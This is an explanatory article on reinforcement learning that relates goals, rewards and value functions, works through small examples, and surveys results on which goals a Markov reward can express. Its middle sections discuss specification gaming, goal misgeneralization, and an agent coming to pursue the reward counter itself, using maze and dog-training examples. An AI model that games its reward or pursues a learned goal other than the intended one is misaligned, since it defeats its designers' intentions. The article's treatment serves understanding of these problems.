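# Goals, Rewards and Value Functions: How They Relate and When One Can Be Inferred from Another

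## What are goals, rewards and values, and how do they differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns how to behave from numerical scores. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment, the environment changes, and the agent receives a score for how good that step was. Over many attempts, the agent learns to favour actions that lead to high scores. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, walking robots and large language models in this way.

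A reward is the score an agent receives for a single step. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards. "Goal" is a looser word, which people use for what the designer wanted, for the score itself, and for the end towards which the finished agent steers. In simple textbook examples these all align, which makes them easy to confuse. But they are different kinds of thing, and it matters a lot whether we can infer one from another, such as what a person wants from their choices, or what an AI system will pursue in use from its behaviour in tests.

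### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s, moves to a new state s' with probability p(s'|s,a), and receives the reward R(s,a,s'), a single number. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a condition on the state, which must contain everything about the past that still matters for the future. In chess, for example, the positions of the pieces are not enough to define the state, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has already moved.

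In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of four cells, S0, S1, S2 and G. It starts in S0 and has two actions, left and right. Right moves it one cell towards G. Left moves it one cell back, or leaves it where it is if it is in S0. Every step earns a reward of 0 except the step into G, which earns 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s, written π(a|s). "Always go right" is a policy for the corridor, and so is "toss a coin in every cell".

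Whether the reward comes from inside or outside the agent is partly a matter of convention. Sutton and Barto treat the reward as computed outside the agent, even when the computation happens inside a robot's or animal's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, follows that convention for MDPs but also depicts an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. Such an agent has a goal before it has any reward, whereas in the corridor example the environment supplies the reward and any goal the agent ends up with comes later.

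An agent that cared only about its next reward would have no reason to set out from S0, since the first two steps earn nothing. What it should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the whole run, with each reward shrunk by the discount factor γ for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The straight walk from S0 receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A walk that first wastes a step by walking into the end wall receives the 1 a step later, so its return is only 0.729.

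Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Discounting also favours getting rewards sooner. Murphy offers another interpretation, in which the agent behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1 − γ of stopping at the next step. Murphy considers choosing γ, like choosing the reward, to be the designer's job.

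### Value

The value of a state under a policy π is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows π:

Vπ(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s, follow π]

The action value Qπ(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Q is more convenient than the state value for choosing actions, because an agent with a table of Q-values can take the action with the highest value in its current state without knowing where the actions lead.

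Nobody has to add up infinitely many rewards to find these numbers. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state, and taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γVπ(s')]

In words, the value of a state is the average, over the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For the best possible policy a maximum over actions replaces the average over actions, and the value takes a star:

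V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) [R(s,a,s') + γV∗(s')]

We can solve the corridor by working backwards from G. Nothing happens after G, so V∗(G) = 0. From S2, a step right earns 1 and leads to G, so V∗(S2) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. From S1, a step right earns nothing and leads to S2, so V∗(S1) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V∗(S0) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The last column below gives the values for an agent that tosses a fair coin in every cell, calculated with the averaging form of the equation.

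| Cell | Reward for a step right | V∗ | Q∗ of right | Q∗ of left | V of the coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.43 |
| S1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.52 |
| S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| G | none | 0 | none | none | 0 |

S1 has a value of 0.9, though the agent receives no reward for entering it or on its next step. The only reward in the corridor comes on entering G, but G has the lowest value of the four cells because an agent already there can receive no further reward. Anyone who assumed that the agent's destination was the state with the highest value would therefore pick S2, one cell short of G.

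Values also depend on the policy as much as on the state. The coin-tosser and the straight walker face the same rewards, but S0 has a value of 0.43 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The discount factor matters just as much. At γ = 0, only S2 has a nonzero value. At γ = 1, all three cells and both actions in each have a value of 1, because the agent can always reach G eventually, so the Q-table gives no reason to go right rather than left. Murphy works through a similar line of cells and also concludes that a discount factor slightly below 1 makes the agent take the shortest path.

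Reward and value can differ in size as well as in where they occur. Sutton and Barto describe a grid of twenty-five cells in which any move from cell A gives a reward of 10, any move from cell B gives 5, and bumping into the edge gives −1. Each move from A or B also takes the agent to another cell. For an agent that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, A has a value of 8.8 and B has a value of 5.3. A's value is lower than its reward because the agent lands near the edge and will probably bump into it, while B's value is higher than its reward.

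An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot solve the Bellman equation, but it can learn values from experience. Temporal-difference learning nudges the estimate for each state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s') − V(s)]

Here η is the size of the nudge. Suppose η is 0.5, all estimates start at 0, and the agent walks straight to G each time. On the first walk, only S2 changes, to 0.5. On the second, S1 rises to 0.225, and on the third, S0 rises to about 0.10. The reward reaches S0 only through a chain of predictions, and the agent's values are wrong before the chain is complete. A value function read out of a real agent is an estimate of this sort, made partway through or at the end of training.

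### Two senses of "goal"

The agent's goal in the corridor can be described as reaching G or as getting as much return as possible. The essay *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) names these two kinds of goal. G is a *target state*, a state of the world that the agent's actions aim at. The return is a *success metric*, a quantity that scores outcomes as better or worse. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum for AI safety, uses the first sense when it defines a goal as a world-state that an agent tries to achieve. Sutton and Barto use the second in their "reward hypothesis", the conjecture that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward.

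Reward is a goal only in the sense of a metric. A reward function attaches a number to every possible step, including those the agent will never take, and no step in the list carries the label "destination". Which state the agent should head for depends on the rest of the MDP too. Give the corridor a side door in S0 that leads to a cell H, pays 0.5 and ends the episode. At γ = 0.9 the walk to G is worth 0.81, and the best policy ignores the door. At γ = 0.5 the same walk is worth 0.25, and the best policy leaves by the door. The designer has not touched the reward function, and the target state has moved from G to H. (The switch comes where γ² = 0.5, at a γ of about 0.71.)

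A metric can also have no end state to reach. Sutton and Barto describe a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, in which the reward is the rate of production at each moment. There is always more of the chemical to produce, so the controller never completes its task.

Target states differ from metrics in that an agent can be closer to or further from them. Ngo (2026) observes in *On goal-models* that one can speak of the distance between a belief and a goal, and of moving towards the goal, but that neither notion makes sense for a reward or utility function. In the corridor, the cell G is three steps from S0. Values partly capture this distance. V∗ rises from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the agent approaches G, and since V∗ = 0.9^(n−1), where n is the number of steps remaining, we can calculate n from V∗. This calculation requires a known γ, a single reward and a fixed best policy,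 which are hard conditions to meet outside a corridor.

A designer can state a task as a goal or as a reward. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compares the two as alternative ways of giving instructions. It reports a user study of how well people without AI expertise could direct a system with each, and how well they could predict what the system would do under a given specification.

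The metric in *Two Notions of a Goal* measures success from the agent's own perspective, not from that of someone trying to align it, as its author explained in a reply to a reader. The trainer chooses the reward, and it takes a further argument to show that a trained agent has adopted that reward as its own standard. The researcher Alex Turner has argued that in general it has not. An agent might come to treat reward as a target state, by aiming to make a counter go up, but this would be a fact about what it had learned and would not follow from the definition of reward.

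### Utility and reward

Mikulik's essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Evolution optimised humans for replication, and humans do have children, start families and worry about their legacy. But few of them pursue replication as such. Mikulik remarks that gamete donation would be far more popular if they did. Similarly, designers optimised bottle caps to keep bottles shut, but a bottle cap has no objective at all. Knowing what a process selected for therefore doesn't tell us whether the product has an objective or, if it does, what that objective is. Mikulik loosely and metaphorically calls the objective that a trained system actually pursues its "utility", and uses "reward" for the signal that trained it.

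In one example, an agent is trained in a maze, where it earns reward for reaching the exit door, which is always red. Its trainers then freeze the policy and put it in new mazes with blue doors and red objects. The agent may go to the blue doors, it may lose its ability to navigate and walk into walls, or it may competently and consistently make its way to the red objects. In the last case, the agent has kept its skill at navigating mazes but has been pursuing something other than doors.

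Mikulik supports the distinction by pointing out that in standard training, the reward adjusts the policy between actions, but the policy does not receive the reward when it chooses an action. Mikulik concludes that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, since nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. But people often pursue things they have no direct access to, such as a good reputation after death, and an agent could likewise act on a belief about how its trainers will score it. The distinction needs only the weaker claim that an agent must have some representation of whatever it pursues, since that representation can be wrong or be of something other than the reward.

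*Utility versus Reward function* distinguishes utility from reward differently, by what each is a function of. The agent receives a reward based on its past actions and observations, while utility depends on the state of the world and isn't received by anyone. For example, suppose a sensor at the entrance to G issues the reward when it detects the agent. If the sensor misfires while the agent is still in S1, the reward is 1 but the utility of being in G is 0. This distinction is between two kinds of function, whereas Mikulik's is between a training signal and the trained system's aim. A writer who says that utility is not reward may mean either distinction.

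### Goals as representations

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, single out two properties of an agent's representation of its goals. First, goals control rational behaviour. Someone with the goal of running the Boston marathon, for example, trains, eats sensibly and turns up on the day. Second, goals combine with other goals and with knowledge. If the runner also wants to avoid injury, they lengthen their practice runs more gradually, and if they learn that stretching prevents injury, they add it to their routine.

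Goals combine with knowledge, and psychologists have long used this property to test whether animals have them. They move the water in a maze to a new place and see whether a rat, after minimal further training, still runs to the old one. A rat that stops has something like a goal, while one that carries on has a habit. The same test works in the corridor if the exit moves to the far left and the agent can learn this. An agent with only the Q-table above keeps walking right until enough failed runs have lowered its values, whereas an agent with a map and a stored aim of reaching the exit turns round at once. Before the move, the two behaved identically. A table of values can therefore produce behaviour that looks purposeful even if nothing in the agent would count as a goal by Abel and Ho's standard.

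Goals can be combined directly, but not by combining the behaviours they produce. Imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and takes the best route past both. In another situation it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, and takes a different route. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If we combine the goals first, the best route collects all three.

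Abel and Ho apply the linguistic distinction between an expression's form and its meaning to reinforcement learning. Rewards are like words, and values are like sentences, built from rewards across time and across possible outcomes. Both refer to a preference between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and neither does the reward of 1 in the corridor. If entering G gave a reward of 100 instead, the agent would walk the same way. On this view, reward is part of the notation for writing down a goal, which fits its role as a metric. The view doesn't settle whether the trained agent has learned the goal that the notation was meant to express.

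### The intended goal, the reward and the learned goal

Three things therefore need separate names. The *intended goal* is what the designer or trainer wants the agent to achieve. The *reward* determines which behavior training actually reinforces. The *learned goal* is what the trained agent pursues, including in situations training never covered.

Dog training shows how goals, rewards and values can differ. Suppose an owner wants a dog to stay calm when visitors come. Calmness is hard to measure, so the owner gives the dog a treat whenever the doorbell rings and it goes to its mat. The owner stands beside the treat jar during every session, and the dog learns to go to the mat when somebody is standing by the jar. During training, the bell rings, the dog goes to its mat, and the visitor comes in undisturbed. One day, the dog goes to its mat and earns its treat, but barks at a guest for ten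 minutes, which is not what the owner wanted. On another day, the bell rings while the owner is in the garden, and the dog, seeing nobody by the jar, charges at the door, so it neither stays calm nor earns a treat. When the owner goes to refill the jar on a quiet afternoon, the dog goes to its mat even though no bell has rung and no visitor has come.

Better training sessions of the same kind would not have exposed any of this, because in those sessions the intention, the reward and the learned goal coincide. The two gaps also need different fixes. *Reward Function Design*, a starter guide for researchers, calls the gap between intention and reward *specification gaming*, and the gap between reward and learned goal *goal misgeneralization*. The barking on the mat comes from the owner's mistake about what to reward, and a treat for silence would fix it. The dog charges at the door because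 it learned about the jar, even though the rule for giving treats was clear about doorbells. Rewriting the rule would not help, but holding some sessions with the owner out of the room might.

### Why infer goals at all?

If a system will only ever meet the situations it trained in, a record of what it did there is enough to predict its behavior, and describing its goals adds nothing. Goals help with prediction when the situation is new. Knowing only that the corridor agent goes right doesn't tell us what it will do when a wall blocks the way or the exit moves, but if we know that it is heading for the exit, we can make a fair guess, provided it is competent enough to find another route.

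Helping a person requires the same inference, this time about the person's goal. A household robot that sees someone carrying boxes to a locked door should unlock the door. Copying the person by carrying another box to the door would not help.

The third use is to check a trained system before relying on it. Mikulik describes two ways to do this. One is to treat the system as a black box and infer an objective from its decisions and their results, for example by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. The other is to look inside the system and try to understand the algorithm it runs. Mikulik prefers the second because an account of how a system decides explains more than a generalisation about what it does. The maze shows why behaviour may not be enough. As long as every exit is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent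 that seeks red things behave identically.

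## Which goals can be written as a reward function?

Inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour, or designing one for a task, makes sense only if some reward function fits the goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the general form of this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which equates pursuing a goal with maximising expected cumulative reward. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports a public conversation in which Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas discussed what it means for decision-making and moral thought.

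If a goal is a single policy, with a fixed action for each state, the hypothesis is true and easy to prove. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the agent a reward of +1 whenever it takes the policy's action and −1 whenever it doesn't. (Where a run can end, 0 and −1 are safer, since an agent earning +1 a step might take a wrong action to keep the run going.) But a designer who can already write down the right action in every state has left the agent nothing to work out. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to behavioural definitions of goals in general. A single policy also leaves out how bad each failure is. In a grid with a goal cell and a fire cell, standing still and walking into the fire both miss the goal, but most designers would much prefer the agent to stand still.

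### Three kinds of task

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and must find a reward function that leads Bob, who maximises value, to carry it out. The paper considers three forms the task might take.

A task might be defined as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses this task if every acceptable policy has a higher value in the start state than every unacceptable one. Under a stricter standard, the acceptable policies must also all have the same value in the start state.

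She might instead rank policies, with some excellent, some passable, some to avoid entirely, and no opinion about the rest. The policies' values in the start state must then follow her ranking. Or she might rank trajectories, which are sequences of events of a fixed length, and the trajectories' returns must follow that ranking. For example, she might want the agent to "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that, reach the halfway point in under twenty".

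The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step and not on earlier ones. Under this restriction, each of the three forms includes tasks that no reward can express. Some of these failures are trivial. For example, if two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they have the same value, so no reward can rank one above the other.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

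An agent alternates forever between two states, morning and evening. In each state it drinks tea or coffee, and its choice doesn't affect the next state. The task is to drink different things in the two states. Two deterministic policies are good, tea then coffee (TC) and coffee then tea (CT), and two are bad, TT and CC.

Write m(T) and m(C) for the rewards for tea and coffee in the morning, and e(T) and e(C) for those in the evening. The agent's day repeats every two steps, so starting from the morning, the value of tea then coffee is

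V(TC) = [m(T) + γe(C)] / (1 − γ²)

and the other three values have the same form. Now add the two good values together, and then the two bad ones:

V(TC) + V(CT) = [m(T) + m(C) + γe(T) + γe(C)] / (1 − γ²)

V(TT) + V(CC) = [m(T) + m(C) + γe(T) + γe(C)] / (1 − γ²)

The two sums are equal whatever the rewards are. But if both good policies were better than both bad ones, the good policies' sum would be larger. So no Markov reward expresses the task.

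For example, let γ be 0.9, and let the reward be 1 for tea in the morning and 1 for coffee in the evening. Then TC has a value of 10, but CT has a value of 0, which is below the bad policies TT (5.26) and CC (4.74). The values of TC and CT add up to 10, and so do those of TT and CC. Any change to the rewards that raises the value of CT must lower the value of TC or raise the value of a bad policy.

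The sums match because the agent's choices don't affect how often it visits each state. Abel and colleagues show that the task remains inexpressible even when the choices do affect this. Suppose some reward ranked both good policies above the bad ones. One of the good policies would be optimal, and by a standard theorem, any other policy can reach an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without its value falling. But changing one drink in a good policy gives a bad policy, which would then be at least as valuable as the good one, contradicting the ranking.

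The same arithmetic shows that the two standards for acceptable policies differ. Suppose the task is "drink tea at least once a day", so only CC is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for every tea gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74 and gives CC a value of 0, which meets the looser standard. The stricter standard, which requires the three acceptable policies to tie, cannot be met. Because V(CC) = V(TC) + V(CT) − V(TT), CC would then have the same value as the other three.

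### Finding the reward, if there is one

Alice can use the same method for every task instead of writing a new proof each time. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each state-action pair is the expected discounted number of times the agent encounters it. In the example, morning rewards have a weight of 5.26 and evening rewards 4.74. Once Alice has the weights, she can write "this policy is better than that one" as a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. She then uses linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to find rewards that satisfy every inequality with the largest possible margin. If the largest margin is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

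For a set of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues show that it is enough to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them by a single action. The running time grows polynomially with the number of comparisons, but there can be very many of them, since ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 deterministic policies. The method also requires that rewards can be any number. If each reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward function fits an ordering is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for all cases.

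A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Suppose the task is to take action 1 in state X and action 2 in state Y. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state, so an agent doing the task ends up staying in X, and a reward for being in X expresses the task. In another environment, the effects of the actions are swapped, so the agent ends up staying in Y. No reward that depends only on the state works in both environments, so the designer of such a reward has to know which one the agent will act in.

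Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by running the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies. They drew 200 sets for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function that expressed them, so inexpressible tasks aren't confined to specially built examples. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. But a random set of policies is not much like anything a person would want, so these shares are weak evidence of how many human goals a reward function would miss.

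A second experiment used the grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice's two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. Agents trained on the algorithm's reward soon learned one of these policies, while agents trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire settled on slightly different behaviour. The usual reward was reasonable, but it expressed a slightly different task.

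### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over outcomes rather than policies. The outcomes are histories, which are sequences of observations and actions that an agent might experience, and lotteries over histories. The environment isn't part of the definition. It only determines which lotteries the agent can bring about. One policy is better than another if it produces the better lottery over histories at every length from some point onwards.

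They prove that a Markov reward matches such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and are equivalent to the existence of a utility function u, which gives each history a number such that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected number. This already yields a reward of sorts, since we can pay the agent at each step the change in u. But the payment may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes that dependence. For any lotteries A and B and any single step t, it requires indifference between two mixtures:

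[1/(1+γ(t))] (t then A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1+γ(t))] (t then B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))] A

In terms of utility, this means that u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it. To get a reward, give the empty history a utility of 0, let B be the empty history and write r(t) for u(t). For any history h, the equation becomes

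u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the formula for a discounted return. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The discount factor in the theorem may vary from step to step. It has to be 0 at a step that ends an episode, for example, so a single fixed γ would cover fewer goals.

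Each axiom rules out some goals that people might have.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that some goods may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Their examples include happiness and justice, and they draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length. We can tell incomparability from indifference by improving one option slightly. If you are indifferent between two jobs, an extra £10 a year for one should make you prefer it, so if you still have no preference, you weren't indifferent. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also mention incommensurable goods, which have no common unit of measurement, such as a walk on the beach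 and a breakfast. Completeness alone doesn't exclude these, since someone who always puts safety before speed can rank every option without any rate of exchange between the two. A common scale is required only when continuity is also assumed.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. A cyclist might plan to take the quicker of two routes, or the prettier one if their times are within a minute of each other. Suppose three routes take 10, 10.8 and 11.6 minutes, and each is prettier than the one before. The cyclist then prefers the second to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third. Most people would want to fix this plan rather than find a reward function for it, and Bowling and colleagues take the same view.

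Under the independence axiom, mixing the same alternative into both options never reverses a preference. Limits on averages break this axiom. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot wants it to deliver as many parcels as possible while scratching at most 1 door a day on average. Driving fast delivers 10 parcels a day and scratches 2 doors, while driving slowly delivers 4 parcels and scratches none. The owner prefers slow driving because fast driving breaks the limit. But if a coin flip decides each morning whether the robot goes out, fast driving averages 5 parcels and 1 scratch, which is allowed, and slow driving averages only 2 parcels, so the owner prefers fast driving.

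An MDP with limits like this is called a constrained MDP. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, presented such problems as a challenge to the hypothesis and remarked that most of the problems we want to solve seem easiest to specify with several objectives. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar argument about living things. A single number can combine several drives, such as hunger and thirst, with weights that depend on the animal's state. But drives that set a minimum to reach in expectation break independence, just as the robot's limit does.

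Bowling and colleagues think the constrained goal itself may be at fault. Before the coin toss, the owner wants the robot to drive fast if it goes out. Once the toss has sent it out, driving fast means 2 expected scratches, so the owner wants it to drive slowly. What the owner wants in one situation therefore depends on another that did not happen. This objection is strong when the limit applies to a single day, but weaker when it applies to a large fleet, where half the robots really are at home.

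Attitudes to risk can also violate independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. This is the Allais paradox, which Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite as a reason to doubt that rewards can express every attitude to risk.

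Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a goal that violates this, in which any chance of a particular disaster is worse than any safe outcome. Let A be the best safe outcome, B the worst safe outcome and C the disaster. Any mixture that includes some chance of C is worse than B, while A alone is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B. No finite penalty captures this goal. If the penalty for touching lava is 1,000 and a shortcut adds 1 to the reward, the agent takes the shortcut whenever the risk of touching lava is below about 1 in 1,000.

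In any single finite MDP, though, a large enough penalty picks out the safest policy, and the fastest among equally safe ones, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies. How large the penalty must be depends on the MDP. Abel and colleagues ask about one known environment, while Bowling and colleagues ask about all environments at once, so their questions can have different answers for the same goal.

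The tea-and-coffee task violates temporal γ-indifference, which forbids the first step from reversing the preference between two futures. In this task, coffee is the better evening drink after tea in the morning, and tea is better after coffee.

### Memory, several rewards and priorities

Adding memory to the state solves the last of these problems. If we split the evening into two states, "evening after tea" and "evening after coffee", and give a reward of 1 for the drink the agent hasn't had, the reward is Markov again and can express the task. A state that includes the whole history allows any goal that satisfies the first four axioms, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the history, and the agent will hardly ever see the same one twice. In practice, designers have to choose a few facts to remember, as they do when they build a reward machine.

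Memory also helps with some attitudes to risk. Suppose a fair coin flip gives an agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what the coin gave, its total is exactly 1. With a penalty of more than 2 per unit of variance, the second plan is better, and the agent must remember the flip to carry it out. Bowling and colleagues treat this as a failure of the fifth axiom that a larger state can fix. A larger state does allow the best policy to be found, but it doesn't recover the full ranking of policies, because the variance of a mixture is not the average of the variances, so the penalty also breaks independence. The limit on scratched doors has the same problem. It concerns an average over possible days, and no record of a single day can show whether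 the robot has met it.

Several reward functions together can express goals that a single one cannot. In the original tea-and-coffee task, without any memory, suppose one reward function gives 1 for every tea, another gives 1 for every coffee, and a policy is accepted if its value is at least 4 on both. At γ = 0.9, TC and CT score 5.26 on one and 4.74 on the other, while TT and CC each score 0 on one. This test accepts exactly the right deterministic policies. However, it also accepts an agent that tosses a coin for every drink, which scores 5 on both but has the same drink twice on half its days.

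In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared seventeen ways of stating an objective, pair by pair. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. An ordinary reward can't express the goal of making some event at least 50% likely, with no credit for going beyond that, because any reward that makes the event attractive at all also makes 90% better than 50%. Several of the alternatives can each express something that the others can't, and the most expressive ones are probably too hard to optimise in general. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether the goals that break the axioms are reasonable, or whether a sensible person would give them up.

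Strict priorities are a more modest extension. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that if we drop the continuity axiom and keep the other three von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, utility becomes a list of numbers compared in order, with later entries used only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequential decisions. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward when the route to it is riskier, but takes the higher reward when both routes are equally risky. They show that the best policies in this setting keep many convenient properties that they lose in constrained MDPs. However, strict priorities make for an extreme goal. When safety comes first, the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in anything else. Exact ties will be rare when probabilities are estimated, so lower priorities such as speed may never affect the agent's choice.

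*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* cites findings that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features rather than one common reward. These findings concern how animals learn and are less direct evidence about which goals can be written as a reward function, because a brain could use many signals to pursue a goal that a single number could express.

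### Reward as form, preference as meaning

These replies all change the language the designer uses to write the goal. Abel and Ho propose that rewards are the form of a goal and preferences between policies are its meaning. On this view, the theorems above describe which preferences Markov rewards can express. Two different rewards can also express the same goal, as when a designer adds certain bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

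Goals with much the same meaning can differ in how easy they are to use. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to similar behaviour, but the second is a better start for a plan, because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Markov rewards are popular in large part because they are convenient in a similar way. They allow dynamic programming, the method that solved the corridor step by step, working backwards from G. Abel and Ho suggest that researchers settled on the usual ways of adding up rewards partly because these make value easy to compute.

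The table lists the goal languages in their comparison, with a short description of each and its expressive power relative to Markov reward.

| Goal language | What the agent aims for | Expressive power |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The highest expected discounted return | Baseline |
| Distributional | The same, with a record of the whole spread of returns | Same |
| First-order logic | A state that meets a stated condition | Same |
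| Average reward | The highest reward per step in the long run | Greater |
| Risk-sensitive | A balance between return and risk | Greater |
| Constrained | The highest return within limits on other totals | Greater |
| Lexicographic | The first priority, with later ones to break ties | Greater |
| Satisficing | A result that is good enough | Greater |
| Blackwell optimal | A policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1 | Greater |
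| Temporal logic | A course of events that meets a stated condition | Greater, including timing |
| Reward programs | The rewards that a written program computes | Greater, including timing |

"Greater" expressiveness can only mean that a language expresses some goals that Markov rewards miss. By the stricter test that Subramani and colleagues use, neither average reward nor temporal logic is more expressive than Markov reward, because each also misses some goals that Markov rewards can express. An average over an endless run ignores anything that happens only at the start, so it can't express a preference for the agent that reaches the same routine sooner. A temporal-logic formula is either true or false of a course of events, so it can't rank three fixed routes as good, better and best.

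Abel and Ho expect that any account of goals will reduce to some kind of preference relation. Two years earlier, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan had called preferences just another language for goals and predicted that there would be more. Incomparable goods are a useful test of which view is right. If a person really has no ranking of happiness against justice, their preference relation is incomplete. A reward function can't leave the two unranked, so whoever writes it has to supply a ranking that the person never gave.

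## How is a control objective turned into a reward, and when does the translation fail?

Designers often start with a control objective, which is a requirement on the agent's whole run, such as "reach the exit and never touch the lava". Each run either meets the objective or doesn't, so the obvious score for a policy is the probability that a run meets it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead maximise a discounted sum of step-by-step rewards, so the designer has to translate the objective into a reward. The designer also has to do this before the transition probabilities are known, which is harder than finding a reward for one known MDP.

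### Objectives about whole runs

A reachability objective requires the agent to enter some target state at some point, and a safety objective requires it to stay out of certain states forever. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that computer scientists first used to verify systems, can express both, along with many other objectives. Its formulas combine simple facts about the current state using "and", "or", "not" and four operators about time. X means "at the next step", F means "eventually", G means "always", and "a U b" means that a holds until b does, and that b eventually holds. The first three examples below come from *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021).

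| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| F goal | A car eventually reaches its goal |
| G up | A pole stays upright for ever |
| F G up | A pendulum eventually swings up and then stays up |
| (not lava) U exit | The agent reaches the exit and touches no lava on the way |
| G F charger | A robot returns to its charger again and again, for ever |

None of these objectives has a deadline. A car that hasn't reached its goal after a million steps may still reach it, and a pole that has stayed up for a million steps may still fall. By contrast, two steps are enough to tell whether "the pole is up now and at the next step" is met. Yang and colleagues call an objective finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether it is met.

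### From formula to reward machine

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to turn a formula into a reward. A program first compiles the formula into an automaton, a device with a finite number of internal states that change as events happen. Its current state records progress on the task. The designer then pairs each state of the environment with each state of the automaton to form a larger MDP, called the product MDP. Finally, the designer attaches rewards to the steps in the product MDP that count as success and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on it.

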